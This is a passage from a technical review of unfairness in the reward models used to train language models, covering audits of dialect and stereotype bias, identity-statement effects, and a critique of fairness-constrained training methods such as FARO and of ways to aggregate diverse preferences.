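Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure of fairness depends on the zero point of the reward scores, which is arbitrary. They divide the largest gap between two disciplines by the model's overall average score. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, had the results closest to zero, at 12% and 10%, while the largest was 263%. If two groups average 0.5 and 1.5, the gap is 100% of the overall average, and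 adding 9 to every score reduces it to 10% without changing how the model ranks any answers. One model's result was −112% because its average score was negative. By the share of variation explained, which doesn't depend on the zero point, the top-ranked model was the second most unequal of the eight.

Equal average reward is a poor test of fairness when groups' prompts differ. Abstracts in different fields may differ in length or clarity, so a gap in scores may reflect a real difference in the texts. A more basic problem is that scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt, so adding two points to the score of every answer to an economics prompt would not change the best policy. The gap does matter if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding training examples that score below a fixed threshold. But equal ranking accuracy across groups matters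 more for the answers users receive.

### Less accurate rankings

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models rank answers as accurately in African American Language as in White Mainstream English, their name for what others call standard American English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the US and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 preference records from RewardBench and translated the prompts and both answers into African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked in earlier work. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They then checked whether each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score.

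Every model did worse on the translated records. Average accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, so the models made nearly a fifth more mistakes. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points across models and was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one model gave its highest score to a refusal in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN in the translated version.

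The experiment doesn't directly show how well reward models predict what speakers of African American Language prefer, because no speakers compared the translated answers. Mire and colleagues assume the original preferences still hold. Speakers had also rated the spelling rules as only moderately natural, at 3 out of 5, so some of the drop may come from odd text rather than the dialect.

Comparing reward models' predictions with people's own choices gives more direct evidence. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, found that the models predicted the choices of less educated contributors much less accurately.

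Opinion polls offer another way to check whose views a reward model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from US surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups. Some models matched the public much better than others, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

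Part of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, so it will appear closest to groups whose members are evenly divided. The order of the groups could then be the same across models even if the scores don't reflect any group's opinions.

### Dialect in the answer and in the question

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower scores to African American Language itself. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its machine translation into African American Language, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, most of them tweets and their rewordings. Nine models scored African American Language higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference.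 The tweets came without prompts and were unlike the text that reward models usually score, but the strong evidence of a bias against the dialect still comes only from machine-translated text.

When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in the dialect. A policy trained with such a reward model would learn to answer in mainstream English. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

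A later study found no consistent bias in either direction. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Language. Each pair had the same problem and correct answer, and differed only in the dialect of the question. The standard English version scored 0.43 points higher on average for algorithm problems. Maths problems showed no clear difference, while the African American Language version scored 0.08 points higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

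Elle also scored single tokens, which are words or fragments of words, as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". But the two groups of tokens also differ in meaning and tone, and hardly any of the tokens answers the question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had earlier scored the entire vocabularies of ten reward models this way. They found that the models gave common tokens inflated scores and treated positive words differently from negative ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about dialect.

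The two dialect studies are compatible because they varied different things. Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer, whereas Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. A reward model can score mainstream answers higher without giving lower scores to every answer to a question in dialect. Elle also compared scores across different prompts, and training does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, so it is unsurprising that the direction of the difference varied from task to task. Finding out whether speakers of a dialect get worse answers requires comparing two answers to the same question, as Mire and colleagues did in their accuracy test.

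Elle's experiments with language models also make it less likely that odd text explains the whole drop in that test. The models lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on the reasoning problems when the question was in African American Language, but at most 1.2 points when it contained random character errors or was in another language. Nobody has run the same comparison on reward models' rankings.

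### Stereotypes

A reward model can also favour stereotypes about a group, no matter who is asking. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) audited 27 models with StereoSet, a collection of short texts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A neutral model would score the stereotypical continuation higher about half the time. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, did so.

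| Type of stereotype | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|
| All | 51% |
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 audited models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite, and the figures for profession were the same. For race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured the opposite.

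A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. A third model, ArmoRM-8B, was almost exactly even, although it had favoured gender stereotypes in 67% of the StereoSet pairs. These results need not conflict, because a model that followed stereotypes by scoring "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses could still come out even on WinoGender.

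Prompt wording can also change the results of a bias test. Without an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes, scoring the anti-stereotypical continuation higher in 59% of pairs. But it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a sensible stereotypical one 56% of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added the instruction, these figures fell to 45% and 13%, so the model followed the context but slightly favoured stereotypes. An audit that uses only one form of prompt could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

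Across 24 reward models, those ranked higher on RewardBench avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, but not stereotypes about gender. This is a further reason to doubt Song and colleagues' conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest.

Training a model to avoid harmful text may create a different bias. Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people, and they suggest that harmlessness training may be the cause. This would make sense if the models had learned to associate the names of these groups with abuse. But low scores for single words are hard to interpret. When words were offered as the greatest thing ever, one small model scored both "blacks" and "pathologist" about as low as "killers".

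### Stated identities

The most controlled audits add a statement of identity to otherwise identical text. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put sentences such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer. They trained reward models on Reddit posts, with upvotes as preference labels, and on Anthropic's conversations.

In a Llama-based reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, an answer that began "I am a woman." scored higher than the identical answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and higher than the version with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%. Adding "I am black." reduced it by 15 percentage points.

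These results don't mean that the model generally favors women or Black people. On the Reddit data, an answer with any of the identity statements usually beat the same answer without one, so the model may partly have learned to reward a personal opening. On Anthropic's data, where a language model wrote the answers and a claim to be human is out of place, an answer without a statement usually beat the same answer with a statement about gender. "I am white." also tended to beat "I am black." on this data, the reverse of the Reddit result.

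Stating an identity in the prompt had much less effect. In the survey experiment described above, Elle added a description of a person to each question, told the model to answer as that person, or inserted a question and answer about the person's identity. All three methods changed the match with the group's real opinions only slightly (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and none reliably improved it. One likely reason these results differ from Kumar and colleagues' is that a statement in the prompt applies equally to every answer, so it changes the answers' ranking only if the model connects the identity with what they say.

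Users therefore can't count on getting answers that suit them better by saying who they are. None of these audits used the reward models to train a policy, so it is unknown how much of each bias would appear in the answers users see.

### Where the disparities come from

A reward model's biases could come from the base language model, patterns in the preference data, or the choice of annotators. Researchers have separated the effects of the first two by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

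Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. The original language models already differed in the same way before any preference training, so the difference came from the base models.

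More preference data reduced the difference, but it took about 100,000 records to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together, and versions of a third model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The experiment measured values rather than the treatment of groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's audit suggests that the base model also matters for stereotypes, because the link between RewardBench rank and avoiding stereotypes about race and religion disappeared among models from the same family. But models in a family may also share training data, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment.

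For identity statements, the preference data had a larger effect on bias than the base model. Kumar and colleagues started from several base models with different biases. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon did the opposite. After training on the same Reddit data, the models' biases became similar. Training on Anthropic's conversations produced a different pattern, so the biases must have come largely from the data. Adding copies of the training records with random identity statements and unchanged labels greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy. This suggests the models had been using the statements as a shortcut.

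These findings seem to conflict, because each Reddit dataset had only about 10,000 records, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to overcome the base model's influence. One explanation is that preference data override the base model when they contain a strong pattern, such as a link between personal openings and upvotes. Few annotators' choices depend on whether an answer stresses freedom or love, so the base model's leaning on such matters lasts longer.

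There is much less evidence about annotators. Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to show that African American Language is rare in preference datasets, and they suggest this partly explains the drop in accuracy. But a lack of text in a dialect doesn't show that few annotators speak it. InstructGPT's test on held-out annotators doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI had recruited all the annotators in the same way.

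A direct test would be to give the same prompts and answers to two differently recruited groups of annotators, then train the same base model separately on each group's labels. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because a fairness constraint can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but if the labels reflect only one group's tastes, the developer also needs judgements from people outside that group.

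## Training a reward model under a fairness constraint

A developer who finds such disparities can try to limit them while training the reward model. The most detailed proposal is FARO (fairness aware reward optimisation), which Choi and colleagues first circulated in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. It uses Lagrange multipliers, explained in the first section, to limit differences between groups.

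### Three constraints

FARO treats each preference record as a yes-or-no question: does the reward model score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one? The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability of "yes":

$$p=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each record also carries a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and an allowed attribute, such as age. In one example from Choi and colleagues, an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender. The sensitive attribute divides the records into groups. Let $q_i$ be the average of $p$ over the records of group $i$. The developer chooses one of three constraints:

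- **Demographic parity** limits the gap $|q_i-q_j|$ between any two groups to a tolerance $\gamma$.
- **Equalised odds** takes the averages separately over records that the model ranks correctly and records that it ranks wrongly, and limits the gap in each.
- **Counterfactual fairness** takes the averages separately for each value of the allowed attribute, and limits the gap within each value.

Fairness tests usually count correct decisions. The count changes only when a decision switches between right and wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. FARO instead uses the probability $p$ as a proxy for the count, because $p$ changes smoothly with the scores.

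Comparing every pair of groups soon takes a lot of computation. Three genders and three employment statuses give nine groups and 36 pairs. FARO uses one group as a reference and compares each of the other eight only with that group. This makes the constraint somewhat looser, because if two groups can each differ from the reference by up to 0.05, they can differ from each other by up to 0.10.

Training then alternates between the model and the multipliers:

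1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Start a reward model from random parameters. Minimise its usual loss plus each constraint violation times its multiplier, until the total stops improving.
3. Raise the multipliers on constraints that the model breaks and lower the others, keeping each between zero and a cap $R$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds and return the average of the $T$ models' parameters.

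### A two-group example

Suppose groups A and B have two records each, the tolerance is 0.05, and the first round produces the score differences below.

| Record | Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability $p$ | Weight after the multiplier rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| B1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| B2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.15 |

The averages are 0.81 for A and 0.55 for B. The gap is 0.25, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.20, so with a step size of 1 the multiplier $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.20.

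The last column shows the effect on training. Differentiating the combined objective shows that the constraint multiplies the usual update for each record by a weight:

$$1-\frac{\lambda p}{s_A}\;\text{ in group A},\qquad 1+\frac{\lambda p}{s_B}\;\text{ in group B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' shares of the data, both one half in this example. The constraint therefore works much like giving more weight to records from the group that the model serves worse. But within that group, it adds more weight to B1, which the model already ranks correctly, than to B2, which it ranks incorrectly.

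If the gap didn't close, two more updates would bring the multiplier to 0.60. The weight on A1 would then be slightly negative, and training would start to lower the score of an answer that group A preferred. The model can satisfy the constraint either by improving on B or by getting worse on A, so a developer who cares which happens has to track both averages as well as the gap.

### What the definitions measure

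FARO's demographic parity is stricter and more useful than ordinary demographic parity. Every record lists the preferred answer first, so a high $p$ means that the model agrees with the annotator, and equal averages mean that the model predicts each group's choices equally well. If the two answers were in random order, the average probability that the first one wins would be about one half in every group, and ordinary demographic parity would hold automatically. Equalised odds in Hardt and colleagues' sense would then require the model to give the annotators' choices the same average probability in every group, which is what FARO calls demographic parity.

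Equalising the averages across groups also has a drawback, because some groups' choices are harder to predict. If one group mostly asks for facts and another mostly asks for poems, annotators will agree less about the poems. The model can then equalise the averages only by becoming less confident about the facts.

FARO's version of equalised odds is weak because it conditions on whether the model ranked a record correctly, and so ignores how often the model does so. Suppose the model ranks 90% of group A's records correctly and only 60% of group B's. In both groups, its average probability is 0.8 on the records it gets right and 0.3 on those it gets wrong. The constraint is then met with no gap between the groups, although the model's error rate is four times as high on group B. In the November draft, Choi and colleagues conditioned on the human label instead. But the human label is the same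 for every record when the preferred answer always comes first, so that version would only repeat the demographic parity constraint.

The third constraint is demographic parity within each level of an allowed attribute. The draft also calls it conditional fairness, which is a better name than counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness normally means that a decision about one person would not change if that person had belonged to another group, and checking this requires a causal model, which FARO does not have. The choice of allowed attribute affects which gaps the constraint permits. If a developer chose education, the constraint would compare men with women at each level of education but permit gaps between the levels, such as the one that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

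The smooth proxy has a weakness too, because the gap in probabilities can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings. Choi and colleagues incorrectly state that it is always at least as large. If $p$ is 0.51 on all of group A's records and 0.49 on all of group B's, the gap in probabilities is only 0.02, but the model ranks every record in A correctly and every record in B wrongly. A developer should therefore measure ranking accuracy separately.

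### The fairness certificate

Choi and colleagues give a bound on how far the trained reward model can exceed the chosen tolerance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here a chance of failure, unrelated to the privacy budget), and leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the excess is at most

$$\rho+\frac{R}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

The first term, $\rho$, comes from stopping each round before the model is fully trained. The second shrinks with more rounds. A developer can reduce both by spending more on computing. The third depends on $n_{\min}$, the number of records in the smallest group, and only more data can reduce it.

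FARO's language-model experiments used PRISM, where a group with 1% of the contributors has about 14 people and 580 pairs. At 95% confidence, the third term is 0.07 for that group if all 580 pairs are independent. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other, and if the effective sample size is only the number of people, the term rises to 0.46, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. Combining attributes makes groups even smaller, so the certificate is weakest for the minorities it is supposed to protect.

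The bound can't be right as written. If the cap $R$ is zero, the multipliers stay at zero and FARO becomes ordinary reward model training. The second term is also zero, so the formula would imply that an unconstrained model is fair. A valid version has to require a cap large enough that the penalty for breaking the constraint outweighs the gain.

The proof also relies on convexity to show that the averaged model is fair. But the average probability isn't a convex function of a reward model's parameters, even when only the last layer is trained, and averaging neural networks that started from different random points usually gives a poor network. The November draft let the developer instead keep the model from the round that did best on validation data, which is safer. In practice, a developer has to measure the gap on held-out records from each group.

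### From a fair reward to a fair policy

Users receive the policy's answers, so the reward model's fairness helps them only if it carries over. Choi and colleagues make two claims about this. The first is that training can add only a limited amount of unfairness to the reference policy. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between groups in how often they get some outcome, then

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

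A difference between two rates can't exceed 1, and the square root reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 0.5, so the bound adds no restriction at larger divergences. Choosing the best of 10 answers, as in one of FARO's experiments, gives a divergence of up to about 1.4 by the standard formula, $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Whether the bound holds also doesn't depend on the reward, so it gives no reason to prefer a fair one.

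The formula can also fail below 0.5, because the KL divergence is an average over all prompts and a small group hardly affects it. Suppose the reference policy gives everyone a detailed answer half the time, and training changes nothing for 99% of prompts but ends detailed answers for the other 1%. The average divergence is 0.007, so the formula allows a gap of 0.12, but the actual gap is 0.5.

The second, more important claim is that a policy trained with a FARO reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model on the same data, apart from the small excess in the certificate. The proof starts from the closed-form policy, in which a larger reward difference between two answers gives a larger difference in their probabilities. The next step is the assertion that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model must lead to a smaller gap in the policy.

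This doesn't follow, because the policy also depends on the reference policy. Suppose each group has its own prompts, each prompt has a short and a detailed answer, and $\beta=1$:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who prefer the detailed answer | 50% | 90% |
| Reference policy gives the detailed answer | 90% | 50% |
| Policy trained with the ordinary reward model | 90% | 90% |
| Policy trained with the constrained reward model | 90% | 50% |

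With enough data, the ordinary reward model learns that group A's annotators are indifferent and that group B's favour detail by a reward difference of 2.2. That difference raises group B to 90%, which makes the two groups equal. But this reward model violates the parity constraint, because it gives the annotators' choices an average probability of 0.50 in group A and 0.82 in group B. No reward model can exceed 0.50 in group A, where the choices are evenly split, so with zero tolerance the reward difference in group B must also be zero. Training on the constrained reward model therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and the reference policy's gap of 40 points remains.

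The November draft stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions", a phrase the February version omits. The theorem essentially assumes its conclusion, so it doesn't show when fairness transfers from the reward model to the policy. A fair reward model is more likely to produce a fair policy when the reference policy already treats the groups alike, but a developer trying to correct a biased model starts with a reference policy that doesn't.

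Choi and colleagues also prove that best possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness exist. The proof uses only general facts about continuous functions, so it is not evidence that FARO's trade-offs are better than another method's.

### Results on stereotypes

Most of the evidence for FARO comes from the Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *BBQ*), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one carrying papers and the other in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who was unable to understand the discussion. The text doesn't indicate which man it was, so the right answer is "unknown". Other versions add the missing information, which makes one of the two men the right answer.

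For ambiguous questions, the bias score multiplies the error rate by a measure of direction:

$$\text{bias}=100\times(1-\text{accuracy})\times(2b-1)$$

Here $b$ is the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit the stereotype. The score is zero if the model never guesses or if its guesses fit and contradict stereotypes equally often.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small chat models. For each question, the reward model scored the three options, and they took the highest-scoring one as its answer. The table shows the bias score on ambiguous questions, with accuracy in brackets.

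| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 (63.91%) | 6.81 (63.20%) | 12.96 (63.72%) | 10.55 (62.86%) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 (42.14%) | 9.15 (46.55%) | 10.86 (44.01%) | 9.01 (45.92%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 (58.97%) | 9.11 (59.18%) | 10.87 (57.66%) | 8.04 (58.91%) |

Demographic parity lowered Gemma's score by more than half, by far the best result, but lowered Phi's by 23% and Qwen's by 20%. Conditional parity was more consistent, lowering scores by 24% to 30%. Equalised odds lowered them by only 5% to 12%, as one might expect from such a weak constraint. None of these figures comes with a margin of error.

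For ambiguous questions, accuracy is the share that the model answers with "unknown". Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, so it still named a person in over a third of these questions. According to the formula, the share of those guesses that fitted the stereotype fell from about 70% to 59%. Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with examples in which FARO models decline to guess, but the accuracy figures don't show Gemma declining more often.

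For questions with enough information, the original bias scores were close to zero and changed little. Gemma's score moved slightly further from zero under all three constraints, from −0.81 to as low as −1.01, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

The Gemma baseline, which Choi and colleagues took from published scores, doesn't match Google's figures. Google's *Model Page* (2024) gives Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 83.20% on ambiguous questions and 69.31% on questions with enough information. FARO's table gives 63.91% for the ambiguous questions and 83.20% for those with enough information. Someone may have swapped the columns, either for the baseline alone or for all the Gemma results. FARO reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions by 20 points if only the baseline is wrong, but left it at about 83% if all the rows are. The source of the baseline's bias score of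 14.73 is also unclear, because Google doesn't report one.

The Qwen baseline's bias score depends on how the questions are asked. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) tested nine small models, including the same version of Qwen, and found bias scores near zero for the Qwen family, compared with 11.44 in FARO's table. They warn against relying on this score alone, because a model can score near zero by guessing at random or always answering "unknown".

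A second experiment used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention people's identities. For each prompt, the original model wrote ten answers, the FARO reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. The table gives the toxicity of the chosen answers divided by that of ordinary answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity |
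|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

The reduction is large for Gemma and less than 10% for the other two models. Equalised odds now gives Gemma's best result, although it reduced Gemma's stereotypes the least. That reversal is hard to explain if the fairness constraints drive both results.

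### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of a fairness constraint requires comparing the constrained reward model with an ordinary one trained on the same data. FARO's experiments on BBQ lack this comparison. Their baseline is the original chat model, which was not trained on PRISM and chooses the answers itself, while in the FARO runs a reward model chooses them. The constraint is therefore only one of several changes from the baseline. An ordinary reward model might also have learned from PRISM's contributors to avoid insulting or unfounded answers.

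The constraint requires the model to predict different groups' choices equally well, whereas BBQ tests whether the model relies on stereotypes about the people in a question. A reward model could satisfy the constraint even if annotators in every group shared the same prejudice. Comparing models trained with and without the constraint would show whether it affects BBQ results.

The HolisticBias results may contain a partial answer. The "original" row also gives a ratio between chosen and ordinary answers, so something must have chosen among the answers, but the paper doesn't explain what. If it was an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM, the constraint reduced Gemma's ratio from 0.71 to between 0.19 and 0.46 and had little effect on the other models.

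Choi and colleagues include an unconstrained baseline in an experiment on US census data, where a classifier predicts whether a person has a job. With a demographic parity constraint, the gap in average predictions between groups fell from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. The equalised odds gap, which this constraint does not target, stayed at 0.11. This is reasonable evidence that the training procedure works, but the experiment involves neither preferences nor a language model.

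The experiments involve little policy training. In one test with Gemma, Choi and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and measured accuracy and the fairness gap. They describe the trade-off as particularly robust for $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, although their draft had noted a surprising sensitivity around 0.05. They also give a version of FARO for DPO, which applies the same constraints to the rewards implied by the policy, but report no results for it.

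A proper test would be to train two reward models on PRISM, identical except for the fairness constraint, and use each to train a policy. Held-out contributors from each group would then judge the two policies' answers.

### Hiding the category from the score

Some other methods train a reward model to judge whether text is fair, whereas FARO tries to make an ordinary reward model treat groups fairly. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to score how fair a piece of reasoning is, for instance about who should get bail, so that a system can give biased reasoning less weight. *BiasGRPO* (2026) similarly uses a reward model made specifically to reduce bias.

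*GUARD*, a workshop paper from 2025, is closer to FARO. It tries to make the reward score independent of a sensitive category by minimising their mutual information, which measures how much the score reveals about the category. The reward model trains against an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the category. A standard way to write this game is

$$\min_\phi\,\max_\psi\; L(\phi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log a_\psi(c\mid r_\phi(x,y))\big]$$

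where $L$ is the usual reward model loss, $c$ is the true category, $a_\psi$ is the probability that the adversary gives to it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when seeing the score doesn't help the adversary guess. Unlike FARO, this method targets the whole distribution of scores and not only an average.

That breadth has a drawback. If the adversary identifies a category by its low scores, the reward model can prevent this by adding the same amount to every score in that category, which doesn't change the best policy. Two categories can also have identical score distributions even if the model ranks answers well in one and at random in the other. FARO avoids both problems because its constraints use score differences within a prompt.

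*GUARD* reports nearly neutral results on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical. It also tested the policy trained with PPO and reports a smaller disparity on Anthropic's conversations. However, its categories are expert-defined kinds of harm, 19 in one dataset, and equal scores across them don't imply equal service to different groups of people. A related method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) penalises information about unwanted attributes of an answer, such as its length.

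### Evening out the margins

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, take an approach that needs no group labels. (They are a different group from the Ouyang and colleagues who built InstructGPT.) They treat reward as a resource to divide among preference records. Each record's share is its margin $a_i$, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. To measure how evenly the model divides the reward over $n$ records, they use a family of formulas that includes Jain's index, a measure from computer networking:

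$$J=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Two margins of 2 give an index of 1, margins of 3 and 1 give 0.8, and margins of 4 and 0 give 0.5. One version of the method adds the index to the training objective with a fixed weight, and the other multiplies the loss by a power of the index.

The second version seems to have the wrong sign. The loss is positive and training minimises it, so multiplying it by a number that grows with fairness favours uneven margins. The code may differ from the published formula. But the two versions produced similar results, which makes it harder to attribute those results to more even margins.

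Equal margins aren't obviously desirable either. A margin is supposed to show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and how much better one answer is varies from pair to pair. Making the margins more equal removes some of that information.

The method mainly targets length bias and a difference in scores between kinds of data, neither of which concerns groups of people. An ordinary reward model gave preferred answers an average score of −1.39 on helpfulness records and −4.15 on harmlessness records. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues call this difference unfair, and it could matter to a developer who selects training examples by their raw scores. But the average margins between preferred and rejected answers were 0.87 and 1.08, so the model separated good answers from bad ones about equally in both kinds of data. The fairness measure uses only the margins, so it does not directly bring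 the two levels of scores together, although the paper's plots show that the levels did move closer.

These experiments include an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, which FARO's experiments on BBQ did not. On RewardBench, the two fair versions scored 78.4% and 77.5%, against 78.1% for the ordinary model, so the fairness measure had little effect on accuracy. The researchers also added the measure to DPO and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models' answers and can correct for their length. With Llama 3, the corrected win rate rose from 16.7% to 20.5% for one fair version and 21.1% for the other. A simpler method that only penalises length reached 20.9%, so much of the gain may come from controlling length. But without the correction, the fair versions won 15.7% and 17.0% of comparisons, while the model trained with the length penalty won only 11.2%.

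Ouyang, Hu and colleagues say that their notion of fairness differs from social bias, and they ran only a simple check for social bias, using CrowS-Pairs. The ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher, and the fair versions' scores for the two kinds of sentence were closer together. They present these results as overall score distributions, which don't show how often each model gave the stereotypical sentence in a pair the higher score.

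## When groups want different things

The constraints in the previous section require a reward model to predict every group's choices equally well. That helps when the model has learned less about one group than another, but not when groups disagree about the same answers. Suppose everyone in one group prefers answer A and everyone in another prefers B. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, it gives the first group's choice a probability of 70% and the second group's 30%. It can make these equal only by scoring A and B the same, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from the comparison. Without the constraint, the model scores the larger group's preferred answer higher.

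### How 80% becomes 99.9999%

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, and a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to all their labels. The fit matches the overall win rate, so $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$ and A's lead is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

If four out of five annotators prefer response A and the fifth prefers B, the reward model scores A above B by the same margin as it would if a single annotator had chosen A four times out of five. The model therefore can't distinguish a divided population from one person with a mild preference.

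Policy training then magnifies the lead. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the best policy gives A $4^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. The ratio is 4 at $\beta=1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$, where the 20% who prefer B almost never get it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate that A appears 99.9999% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, and they note that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

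Their remedy splits the KL penalty into two terms, one that keeps the policy close to the reference policy and one, with weight $\alpha$, that rewards variety. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$, the best policy gives $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$, the policy in the example answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. Every user gets the same mix, so a user who wants B gets it one time in five. Overall, 68% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 80% if the policy always answers A. Slocum and colleagues found that a setting between the two extremes worked best in practice. They suggest that favouring the majority can help when disagreement is noise, which may be true of much of the disagreement in Anthropic's conversations, where annotators disagreed 37% of the time.

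### What the pooled model leaves out

Labels also carry little information about how much people care. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the majority gains 1 unit of reward from its preferred option and the minority gains 10 from its own, the majority's option wins 51% of comparisons, so the pooled model scores it higher, even though people would be 2.3 units better off on average with the other option.

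With three or more answers, the pooled model ranks them by how often each one wins against the others in the dataset. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can favour an answer nobody much likes. In the paper's example, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. The ranking can also change with the mix of answers in the dataset, however many labels the developer collects.

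### Pooled and separate reward models

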